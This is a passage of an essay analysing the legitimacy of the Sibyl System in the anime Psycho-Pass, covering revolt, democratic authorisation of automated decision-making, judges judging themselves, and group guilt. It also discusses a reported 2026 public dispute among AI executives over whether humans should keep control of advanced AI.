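This is a serious problem for the results account. If people are safe because the system has trained them to watch and correct themselves, then their safety consists of that control, and the account can't simply treat the control as a separate harm to subtract from the safety.

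Nakamura goes too far, though, in concluding that emancipation tends inevitably to produce new forms of domination. Street lights make people safer without dominating anyone. Foucault's own distinction is more useful. Candy and the gas both guide behaviour, but Kunizuka could not ignore the gas the way Tsunemori could ignore Candy's advice about breakfast. The system dominates its subjects because they can do so little in response, and a different government could offer safety while leaving them more able to respond.

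### Waiting, revolt and private justice

Three characters know enough about the system to reject its right to rule, and they do very different things about it.

Akane Tsunemori leaves the Sibyl System running and waits for something better. The best argument for this is that she has no right to gamble with millions of lives, and that none of those people has asked her to. Siddiqui describes how she also tries to reform the system from inside, often by using its belief that it is ideal to convince it of what it lacks. The concessions she has won this way have saved lives.

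The weakness of Akane Tsunemori's position is that she doesn't say when the system will be replaced, only "someday." At the end of the first season, the system tells her it will let her live because it expects her to keep its secret, both to protect herself and to avoid mass chaos. It has concluded that her conscience makes her safe to leave alone. Waiting is defensible if she is preparing for the replacement, but less so if she is only hoping somebody else will.

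Shogo Makishima revolts against the Sibyl System. He is a murderer, but part of his case is good, because the system's subjects can't vote it out, leave or appeal. John Locke argued in 1689 that people may resist a ruler who has put himself at war with them, and the Sibyl System, which kills people for finding out what it is, is a clear example of such a ruler. Makishima wants people to act on their own will again, and Siddiqui quotes his phrase about the "splendour of people's souls".

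Makishima's methods contradict this. Yuki Funahara has a will of her own, and he cuts her throat to make a point to someone else. His last plan is to poison the crops that feed the country. Starving people would not have more freedom to choose their lives, and he never asks whether they want to take the risk. He acts as though Locke's right of resistance, which belongs to the people, were his personally.

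Shinya Kogami wants to stop one man, Makishima, not to change the government. Siddiqui describes Kogami realising that the law as it stands can't judge Makishima or protect people from him. Kogami is right. The Dominator won't fire at Makishima, and no court will try him. If the police deliver him alive, the system plans to add his brain to its own, which would make a murderer one of the rulers. Locke also thought that where people have no common judge, each of them may punish a wrong. Kogami is in that situation if anyone in a modern city ever is.

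Tsunemori wants to arrest Makishima out of respect for the law, but she has nowhere lawful to take him. She has agreed to capture him for the system in exchange for Kogami's life, so arresting him would in practice deliver him to Kozaburo Toma and the system's other members.

Still, Kogami relies on his own judgment alone while seeking to avenge a dead colleague, and nobody can check him. He is right about Makishima, but another man with the same certainty and the same gun could easily be wrong about someone else. His victim would have no more protection than the Dominator's victims have. Kogami's killing was at most excusable when there were no courts and an attack on the food supply was under way, and it doesn't work as a general rule.

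Tsunemori has the best policy of the three, as long as she is actually working to end the system. Her decision not to destroy it is sound, but that gives her no reason to treat the system's orders as rightful, and she sometimes acts as if it did.

### The election in the 2015 film

*Psycho-Pass: The Movie* includes a vote, which the television series lacks. The Southeast Asia Union (SEAUn) is a federation fighting a civil war. Its leader, Chairman Han, has begun to import the Sibyl System and has installed it in the capital, Shambala Float. Latent criminals there wear collars that can inject a lethal poison if they disobey. Siddiqui notes that the scanners mainly control the poorer part of society.

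Tsunemori goes there to look for Kogami, who is fighting alongside the rebels. She discovers that someone has altered the scanners to ignore Colonel Nicholas Wong and his soldiers, which lets them do as they like. When one of her colleagues restores the scanners, drones turn on the soldiers, and Ginoza kills Wong. Tsunemori then confronts Han and finds that he is an android controlled by the Sibyl System. The system tells her that it engineered these events so that the country would need it.

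Tsunemori argues that denying people a say in their government violates their rights and will lead to more unrest. She demands that Han resign and hold a free and fair election, and the system agrees. After the credits, Kogami hears on the radio that Han is winning.

This result deserves some weight, because people who have lived through a civil war may sincerely prefer scanners to mortar fire, and outsiders living in safety should be slow to tell them they are wrong. Holding an election is also better than not holding one, because it at least commits the winner to the idea that the voters' opinion counts.

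But the voters think Han is a man from their own country, when in fact he is a machine controlled by foreign brains. They also don't know that the system helped create the danger it now offers to protect them from. If they knew these things, they would probably withdraw their support.

Surveillance makes the problem worse because it can discourage people from voting against Han even if it doesn't reveal how they vote. A secret ballot protects voters by hiding what they think of the government, but a Cymatic scan reads stress, so someone who is angry or frightened on the way to vote against him risks a cloudy Hue. It is also unclear whether people in collars, who have the best reasons to vote against him, can vote.

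Finally, the voters depend on the system for peace. If they think the war will start again when the scanners are turned off, their choice is rather like that of the man on Hume's ship. For the election to give Han a real right to rule, the voters would need to know who he is, have other candidates who could keep the peace, and be able to remove him at the next election. Turning off the scanners on polling day would also help.

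### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt think democracy is the best way to give automated decision-making the legitimacy it usually lacks. They first consider consent, but most people can't avoid the systems that matter most, such as a court's risk score, and poor people are the least able to. They then consider public reason, John Rawls's idea that governments should justify basic political arrangements in terms no reasonable person would reject. This works for broad questions, such as whether people should have equal rights, but it doesn't settle how many harmless defendants a court should be willing to lock up to stop one dangerous one, because reasonable people disagree about that.

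Democratic authorisation can handle disagreement. It gives everyone equal influence over the decision, which answers the complaint that some people get to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, say that people must be able to choose their representatives in free and fair elections, know and influence what those representatives will do, and contest their decisions afterwards.

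Voters don't have to design the software themselves. A legislature lets insurance companies sell policies and sets rules about capital and discrimination, but it doesn't set each customer's premium. It could authorise a risk score in the same way, setting limits and letting experts work out the details. Automation needs new authorisation when it moves power to someone new. COMPAS, for example, gave Northpointe some influence over who stayed in jail, a decision that had previously been up to the state.

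A common objection is that real democracies are very unequal, since rich people have more influence than poor people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote can provide some of it. They are more confident in the final version of the article. In its abstract, published in 2025, they describe democratic authorisation as "more promising and broadly applicable" than consent or public reason, though it has problems of its own.

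Stone and Mittelstadt's case is persuasive about who should decide, but it is incomplete. If 95 per cent of Japan, fully informed, voted to keep the Dominators and to go on shooting latent criminals, the system would have far more right to rule than it does now, but the other 5 per cent would still have a strong complaint. Stone and Mittelstadt partly allow for this by saying that abolishing a system is often more appropriate than authorising it. A vote also needs limits on what the majority can do to people, and these usually come from law.

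### What law adds to an accurate score

In *Psycho-Pass Providence*, which is set in 2118, before the third season, the characters argue about law. The government is considering whether to dissolve the Ministry of Justice as the Sibyl System prepares to expand abroad, and Tsunemori opposes the dissolution. The case for it is that a ministry full of lawyers is an unnecessary expense if the system already identifies who is dangerous.

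The plot is a good test of that idea. A paramilitary group called the Peacebreakers, formerly a secret unit of the Foreign Ministry, attacks a ship to get Professor Stronskaya's research, which is the basis for the Conflict Coefficient, a measure that would estimate how likely whole communities are to go to war. The Peacebreakers have implants that keep their Crime Coefficients very low, so a scanner can't detect that they are killers.

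Kasei then shuts the investigation down. The system has agreed to give the Peacebreakers the research and an island in northern Japan as a state of their own, in return for their support for its expansion. Tsunemori raids the island anyway, with Kogami and others.

Better scanners wouldn't have prevented the deal. The system knows that these men are murderers and lets them go because they are useful. A law against murder would at least make the deal illegal, and a judge with some independence could say so. Accurate scores help a ruler identify dangerous people, but they don't limit what it may do with that information, as a law would.

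Law also applies to acts, so a court can ask what a particular man did on the ship and acquit his neighbour who stayed at home. The Conflict Coefficient is a single score for a whole community, so people could suffer for the mood of their town.

At the end of the film, the system promotes Tsunemori to a senior post. At her inauguration ceremony she shoots Kasei, the chief of police, and her own Crime Coefficient stays low. The police take her into custody, and the system's plans to expand are put on hold. The shooting is a crime, but it is also a clever argument for having laws. Everyone in the room saw it, yet she did nothing wrong by the only standard the country has left, so they need a law to explain what she did wrong. It is also reckless, and it depends on her being willing to go to prison.

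People have long been willing to go to prison for breaking laws they thought unjust. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery in 1955, she broke a law, and her arrest helped get segregation on the city's buses struck down. Siddiqui, drawing on the writer Evgeny Morozov, points out that traditional legal systems let people start an argument about a rule by breaking it. A system that stops people before they act prevents the violation that would start the argument.

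Late in the first season, Tsunemori says, "The law doesn't protect people. People protect the law." She sees law as the accumulated feelings of people who have hated evil and tried to live rightly, and she thinks everyone has to protect those feelings because they are easily broken.

Siddiqui takes this to be the philosophy of the whole series. Law depends on people's active efforts, whereas the system imposes its version on a passive population from outside. Siddiqui finds it ironic that the Sibyl System also relies on people's feelings, since it measures their mental states. But Tsunemori's law requires people to act on their feelings, while the system only requires them to feel calm.

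Feelings alone are an unreliable basis for law, though the view is attractive. Many people in Montgomery felt strongly that segregation was right. In the end, Parks's cause was protected by institutions, including a constitution and courts that could overrule a popular city law. Tsunemori's claim is most convincing as a warning that institutions don't maintain themselves. Japan still has its Ministry of Justice throughout the first season, but neither Makishima nor anyone else gets a trial.

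### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, executives at the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. The report relied on people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

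Mills describes reasoning close to the results account. By this reasoning, if AI becomes clearly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove statistically safer than human drivers.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, a view that someone who cared only about results could not hold. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

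Amodei replied the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also thought the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

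Executives at rival companies argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro observes that this resembles Amodei's stated position. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they were building.

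Some of the disagreement may come from confusing a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they don't always think it would be good.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible. A self-driving car doesn't rule its passengers, since they choose where to go. But some tasks, such as deciding who gets parole, are also acts of government. A system can also come to govern by taking on more and more tasks. The Sibyl System grew out of employment tests, and perhaps no one ever decided that it should govern.

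In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that the appeal to democracy is hollow, because all these companies are racing to build machines that will replace people, and nobody voted for this or would if they had the chance. Lovely is guessing how people would vote, and voters rarely approve a new technology in advance. But Lovely is asking the same question as Stone and Mittelstadt, about who has the power and why, and companies can't answer it by making good products. Elected governments could give the companies some legitimacy by setting binding limits on what they build.

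On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That day he also told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces in part. The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, that this seems to be speeding up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain.

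Burnham's principle is a good minimum, but the Sibyl System arguably meets it. Toma and the other members are human, or at least their brains are, and they are firmly in control. A rule that humans must stay in charge must also specify which humans, and how everyone else can remove them. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks. The reports and checks could help with the question of which humans should be in charge, because people outside the companies need to know what has gone wrong before they can hold anyone responsible.

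## Whether the judge must pass its own test

Incident reports and safety checks do little good if the people in charge are exempt from them. The second season of *Psycho-Pass* (2014) is about this problem. Its villain, Kirito Kamui, wants the Sibyl System to take the test it gives everyone else. This would be self-application, in which a ruler submits to the standard it applies to its subjects.

### Kirito Kamui's question

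In May 2099, a plane taking Kamui and his schoolmates on a field trip crashed into a mountain. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, a surgeon named Yohei Masuzaki rebuilt him with parts from 184 children who had died, including pieces of several brains. The children's personalities live on in him alongside his own. Scanners and Dominators measure individuals, so they cannot read him.

In the Anime News Network review *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 8*, Chapman describes Kamui's motive as freeing other people from a system he can never belong to, and calls it lame. Kamui's methods are more interesting. Kotaku Australia points out that he is experimenting to find out how the system works. He tests whether he can fire a Dominator by forcing an Inspector to pull the trigger, whether an Inspector's organs are enough, and whether a Dominator will kill an Inspector.

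The answer to all three questions is yes. In the first episode, Kamui drugs an Inspector, Mizue Shisui, and uses her hand to shoot her partner. He later transplants one of her eyes into his own face, which lets him use a Dominator himself. In the fourth episode, one of his followers takes hostages at a clinic. Risa Aoyanagi, an Inspector trapped inside, overpowers the man and unlocks the doors, but her score has risen during the ordeal and another police unit kills her. Kamui learns from this that an officer's rank gives no protection from a Dominator.

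In the tenth episode he traps about 500 passengers in a flooded subway. Chief Kasei, the system's robot body, orders Akane Tsunemori to set off explosives that would kill him and all the passengers. Tsunemori contacts Kamui instead, and he releases the hostages. In the final episode she leads him to the core, where he asks the system whether it can judge him as a group, and itself as well. Psycho-Pass Wiki lists the readings that follow:

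| Target | Crime Coefficient | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kasei, with Misako Togane operating her | 325.7 | Kamui shoots her |
| The brains in the core | 307.4 | The system destroys some of them |
| The brains that remain | 0 | Nothing |
| Kamui, once the system can read him as a group | Over 400 | The system orders Tsunemori to execute him |

Tsunemori tries to arrest Kamui. Togane's son Sakuya, an Enforcer, interrupts them, and he and Kamui shoot each other dead. The system decides to become able to judge groups as well as individuals.

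Accounts of the scene differ. Aparisi-França writes that Kamui shoots one of the brains, but according to the wiki he shoots the robot. Chapman, in *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 11*, isn't sure whether the shot killed Togane. Chapman also objects that the scene breaks the first season's rules, under which all the members are criminally asymptomatic and none should score over 300. That seems right, and the second season doesn't explain the inconsistency.

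### A dilemma for the ruler

Kotaku Australia compares Kamui's question to the omnipotence paradox, which asks whether an all-powerful being could make a rock too heavy for it to lift. The ninth episode is named after the paradox, but the comparison is loose. Either answer implies that the being is not all-powerful, whereas a judge can judge itself without contradiction, just as a doctor can take her own temperature. The difficulty for the Sibyl System is what it should do about the result.

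If the system exempts itself from the test, its power looks arbitrary, because a high score is then a reason to kill an outsider but not a member of the system. If it takes the test and acquits itself, the result proves little, because the system also designs and runs the test. If it condemns itself, people would find the result easier to believe, as they would a confession, but a score over 300 means death, and Japan depends on the system for food and order.

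A ruler in this position could claim that its job exempts it, judge itself anyway, reform itself, or submit to a judge from outside.

### Exemption by role

Some exemptions are reasonable. An ambulance may run a red light because it could not do its job otherwise. Judges have a much bigger exemption, since in most cases nobody can sue them for damages over their rulings, however bad.

In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl was told she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married and couldn't get pregnant. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue the judge.

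The defence of this immunity is that every case has a loser, and if losers could sue, judges would have a reason to favour whoever was most likely to do so, usually the side that could afford the best lawyers. The Sibyl System's members could similarly argue that they make thousands of unpopular decisions, and that worrying about their own scores might make those decisions worse.

Judicial immunity protects only a judge's rulings. A judge who takes a bribe can go to prison, and one who commits murder can be tried for it. Higher courts can also reverse the rulings, and legislatures can remove the judge. Joining the Sibyl System, however, saved Kozaburo Toma from punishment for earlier killings that had nothing to do with judging anyone.

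In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight principles a government must follow for its rules to count as law. *Declaring Law* (2025) lists them: rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, fairly stable and possible to obey, and officials must administer them in line with their purpose.

Fuller's principles don't rule out every exemption. A sign that bans all vehicles except police cars is public and clear, and an officer who drives past it is following the rule. The members' exemption is worse because nobody has announced it. They also ignore their own published limit of 300 when it suits them, as they did with Shusei Kagari and Koichi Azusawa.

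In a passage that DBx (2021) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Fuller wrote that a government must also respect "the justified expectations" it creates by how it handles matters no announced rule covers. Citizens in Psycho-Pass see Inspectors lose their rank and freedom when their scores rise, so they have good reason to expect that the test applies to everybody.

A defender could reply that any government needs some discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* notes that some writers think official discretion is incompatible with the rule of law, while others think that depends on how the discretion is framed and authorised. Even on the more tolerant view, citizens knew of no authority that allowed Kasei to kill Kagari.

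Announcing the exemption would not be enough, though, because a government could publish a rule that its leaders may kill anyone they like, and then follow it faithfully. An exemption also needs a reason connected to the job, and it should cover only what that reason justifies.

### Judging one's own case

The usual objection to a ruler that judges itself is that it may be biased. A man deciding whether he owes his neighbour money will tend to find that he doesn't, and he may not notice that he is being unfair. Orth (2023), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, traces the maxim that "no man can be judge in his own cause" to the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law more than 1,500 years old.

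Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". Vermeule argues that impartiality is valuable but competes with other values, and that public law often makes officials the judges of their own power. Institutions may also decide their own membership, Vermeule adds. The US House of Representatives, for example, can expel a member by a two-thirds vote. Orth discusses a court that has no constitutional authority to disqualify one of its justices from a case, so in practice the justice whose impartiality is in doubt makes the decision.

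*The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that American judges may hear a case in which they have an interest if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and the case could not otherwise be heard. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had unlawfully cancelled pay rises for federal judges, including the justices. It ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

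The Sibyl System can't justify judging itself by the lack of other judges, because it removed them when it replaced Japan's courts. Necessity is still its best argument, since no working courts are left and nobody else can read a Crime Coefficient.

Another difference is that outsiders could check whether the justices in *Will* had been greedy, because the justices applied a Constitution they hadn't written, heard both sides, and published their reasons. The Sibyl System chose the test, took the reading, and kept the result secret, so outsiders couldn't check it.

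The system's first reading of itself was 307.4, a failing score. If the test had been only a formality, the system would have announced a zero. But a man with a Dominator was standing in front of it. Aparisi-França observes that the system acts only when it is under direct threat, so its honesty then is weak evidence of what it would do without one.

### Reform by removing members

The system first failed the test, then passed it by destroying some of its own brains. Whether this counts as reform depends on how one scores a group, and the series gives no formula. As an invented example, suppose the system has 200 members, of whom 20 score 400 and 180 score 0.

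| | With all 200 members | After removing the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40, which passes | 0, which passes |
| Highest score | 400, which is lethal | 0, which passes |
| Limit for confining a citizen | 100 | 100 |
| Limit for killing a citizen | 300 | 300 |

Judged by its members' average score, the system always passed its own test, but if the highest score is what counts, it deserved to die one day and was innocent the next. Nothing has changed for the people it governs, and a five-year-old who scored over 100 on the first day would still be sent to a facility on the second.

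A ruler that chose to be judged by its members' average score could also pass without removing anybody. If 60 of the 200 members scored 400 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 120, which fails. Recruiting 41 more members who score 0 would bring it just under 100. This would be easy, because the system already recruits people whose scores stay low whatever they do.

The system already uses an average for city blocks, but if fans are right that it had 247 members, it can't have used one on itself. Chapman's review puts the number of brains destroyed at about a dozen, which is only a rough count. If the other members all scored 0, each of those 12 would have needed a score of more than 6,000 to bring the average up to 307.4. The highest score on record in the season is Sakuya Togane's 899. A rule closer to taking the highest member's score fits the scene much better than an average.

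Removing people can reform an institution. A court in which three judges take bribes is better off without them, because the bribes cause bad rulings. But when the Sibyl System destroyed some of its own brains, nobody checked whether they had caused any bad rulings. Perhaps they had argued for milder limits. The system destroyed them because of their scores, which is what critics object to when it happens to citizens.

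Sibyl and Kamui both failed the same test, but only Sibyl could change its composition and take it again. Chapman notes that Kamui has no way to discard the parts of his own brain that push his score over 400.

Siddiqui connects the way the system adapts to its critics with recuperation, the process by which powerful institutions absorb radical ideas and use them for their own ends. The comparison fits well. Kamui demanded that the system judge collectives so that it would be subject to its own judgment, but the change gave it a new power over everyone else.

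### Can a group be guilty when no member is?

The removal makes sense only if the system's guilt lay in particular brains. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can hold judgments that differ from those of its members, and can be responsible for what it does.

Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three members may kill a target only if he is dangerous and nothing gentler would stop him:

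| | Is he dangerous? | Is there no gentler way? | Should we kill him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the first two questions and then applies its rule, it kills the man, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. If it votes directly on killing him, it spares him, but that decision contradicts its answers to the first two questions. To be consistent, a group has to accept some conclusions that most of its members reject.

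So when the man dies, B and C can truthfully say they were against it, and A may have made an honest mistake. List and Pettit think the group itself can still be to blame if it faced a choice that mattered morally, could understand the options and the evidence, and controlled which option it took. They don't think this excuses the members. B may be innocent the first time, but less so if B stays after seeing what the procedure does.

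The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in March 1987 shows why this matters. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, other crew members assumed he had done it, and managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. A manslaughter case against the company failed in 1990 because English law then allowed courts to convict a company only if a senior individual was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that courts could convict a company for how its managers had organised its work.

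The Sibyl System is a very good candidate for group guilt under List and Pettit's conditions, because it can reach joint decisions, understands what killing is, and controls the Dominators. Their theory also suggests a kinder reading of the finale than Chapman's. Perhaps every member would have scored low alone, as the first season requires, and 307.4 was the score of the group. This is at best a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for why Kasei's score was 325.7 when only one brain was operating her.

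Chapman also objects that, apart from Kamui himself, the season contains no group whose score should differ from its members' scores. The third season has one. Anime News Network's review describes a case in which 17 people each do something harmless and together cause a man's death. None of them feels responsible, so presumably no Hue clouds. In the same case, the people behind a loan scam are so remote from the immigrants and poor people they ruined that their scores also stay healthy until someone confronts them with what they did.

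But the 17 people are not a group in List and Pettit's sense, because they had no shared plan and no way of making a decision together. The guilty person is the one who arranged it, and scoring the 17 collectively would punish them for being used. A system that judges groups would need to tell an organisation from a crowd, which it can't do by reading everyone's stress.

### The auditors who became gamblers

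Kamui came from outside the system. In *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 7*, Eisenbeis thinks that the whole franchise explores the question "who watches the watchers?" and that its answer is Akane Tsunemori. The system values having a hostile outsider like her point out its hypocrisies.

One woman who cannot overrule anybody is a weak check on the system, which can also choose her successor. Eisenbeis argues that it wants Arata Shindo to take over her role because he is asymptomatic and such people nearly always become members. The outside critic would then probably later join the people he was criticising.

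The system did once have something more like a proper audit. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Bifrost*, its builders gave it a separate computer in its early days, whose task was to set it problems so that it would improve. They hid this computer beneath the core to protect it from tampering. (The wiki calls the machine the Bifrost System and uses Roundrobin for the tournament people later played on it, while Siddiqui gives the name Roundrobin to the machine.)

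Only the people who already had access could use the hiding place, and they became Bifrost, the secret gambling organisation whose players were called Congressmen. According to Siddiqui, the Congressmen began creating problems to bet on as the system improved and its faults became harder to find. They gave the work to subordinates, who passed it on to ordinary people known as foxes. Nobody's Hue clouded, because each fox did one small favour and never learned what it was for.

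Making money from someone else's faults isn't always corrupting. A short seller who finds fraud at a company bets that its shares will fall, and then has a financial reason to publicize the fraud. Bifrost's members had no duty to report Sibyl's faults to anyone, and publishing them would have ended the profits they made by betting on them in secret.

Even Bifrost had an internal judge, the First Inspector, who was supposed to stop the other Inspectors from abusing their authority. Azusawa, who held that post, attacked the Public Safety Bureau.

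A government agent, Shizuka Homura, wins the tournament and makes the Sibyl System itself a Congressman. Through Kasei, the system thanks the old computer for doing its job and shuts it down. Getting rid of the gamblers was good, but in doing so the system chose to leave itself with no auditor.

Outside judges need judging too, and Bifrost is an extreme case of this problem. If every auditor needs another auditor, the chain never ends.

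The chain can instead form a loop. Voters can remove legislators, legislators can remove judges, and judges can jail a voter or strike down a law. Each of them answers to somebody, so the system doesn't need a perfect judge at the top. Such a loop fails if the people in it all depend on the same patron or all keep the same secret, as Bifrost's did.

### Europe's rules for its own institutions

The European Union's AI Act, which bans some kinds of crime prediction, also applies to the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU office, enforces it against them and can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited kind of AI. A company that does the same risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines on institutions go into the EU's general budget, which also funds the institutions.

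The ruler does submit to its own standard, but it faces much smaller financial penalties. The embarrassment of a public finding against it is probably a bigger threat than the money.

The Act exempts the EU's Court of Justice from the Supervisor's oversight, but only when the Court is acting as a court. The exemption is fairly narrow, because it wouldn't cover software the Court used to sort job applications. The oversight is also circular, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the Supervisor, the Supervisor checks the Parliament's use of AI, and the Court can overturn the Supervisor's decisions.

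An outside judge isn't much use if the people it judges can get the standard changed whenever they fail, as a dispute over police data shows. In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data it had held for more than six months on people with no established link to crime. By the end of June, a new law was in force that let Europol keep much of it. Elected legislators are entitled to change the law, and they did it openly, which is much better than what happens under NONA Tower.

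### When whole towns get a score

Kotaku Australia points out an awkward consequence of Kamui's victory. If the system can judge itself as a group, it can judge other groups too, and good people can belong to a bad group. In *Psycho-Pass Providence*, the Conflict Coefficient would apply such judgments to whole communities.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a town of 1,000 people contains 20 fighters who score 400, while everyone else scores 30. The town is safe if it is judged by its average score, 37.4, but a target for lethal force if it is judged by its highest. A ruler that can choose the formula can use the average for its friends and the maximum for its enemies. The town could also copy the system's own remedy and lower its highest score to 30 by killing the 20 fighters.

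The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits punishing civilians in wartime collectively or for offences they haven't personally committed. Groups can still be held responsible under this principle, as long as the penalty falls on the group's powers. When a court dissolves a criminal company, for example, the receptionist loses her job but isn't imprisoned. Similarly, a guilty verdict against the Sibyl System should have removed its power to confine and kill people, but it kept all its powers and some of its members died instead.

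In *The symptoms of the just* (2018), the legal scholar Daniel Hourigan explains why the system's trial of itself feels so empty, describing it as a legal formalism detached from social recognition. Formalism here means deciding cases by applying the rules correctly, whether or not the people living under them accept them as just. Hourigan argues that wider social recognition therefore always threatens the system's legitimacy. Siddiqui, following Hourigan, adds that even after Kamui's challenge, the system still defines the public it answers to as its own parts, with no role for citizens.

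The point about recognition is persuasive. The system set a limit, measured itself, failed, removed the offending members and passed, all in a basement. But the word "formalism" is too generous, because the system bends rules for itself that it applies to other people. A strict formalist would have objected to the killing of Kagari and the order to kill Azusawa.

Siddiqui reads the season's ending more hopefully. Kamui's death by Dominator shows that the system might one day meet the same fate, which Siddiqui sees as the logical endpoint of holding algorithms accountable, with citizens taking back the authority they had given up. But the citizens in the story regain no authority. They never learn that the system scored 307.4, and street scanners would still treat them as before.
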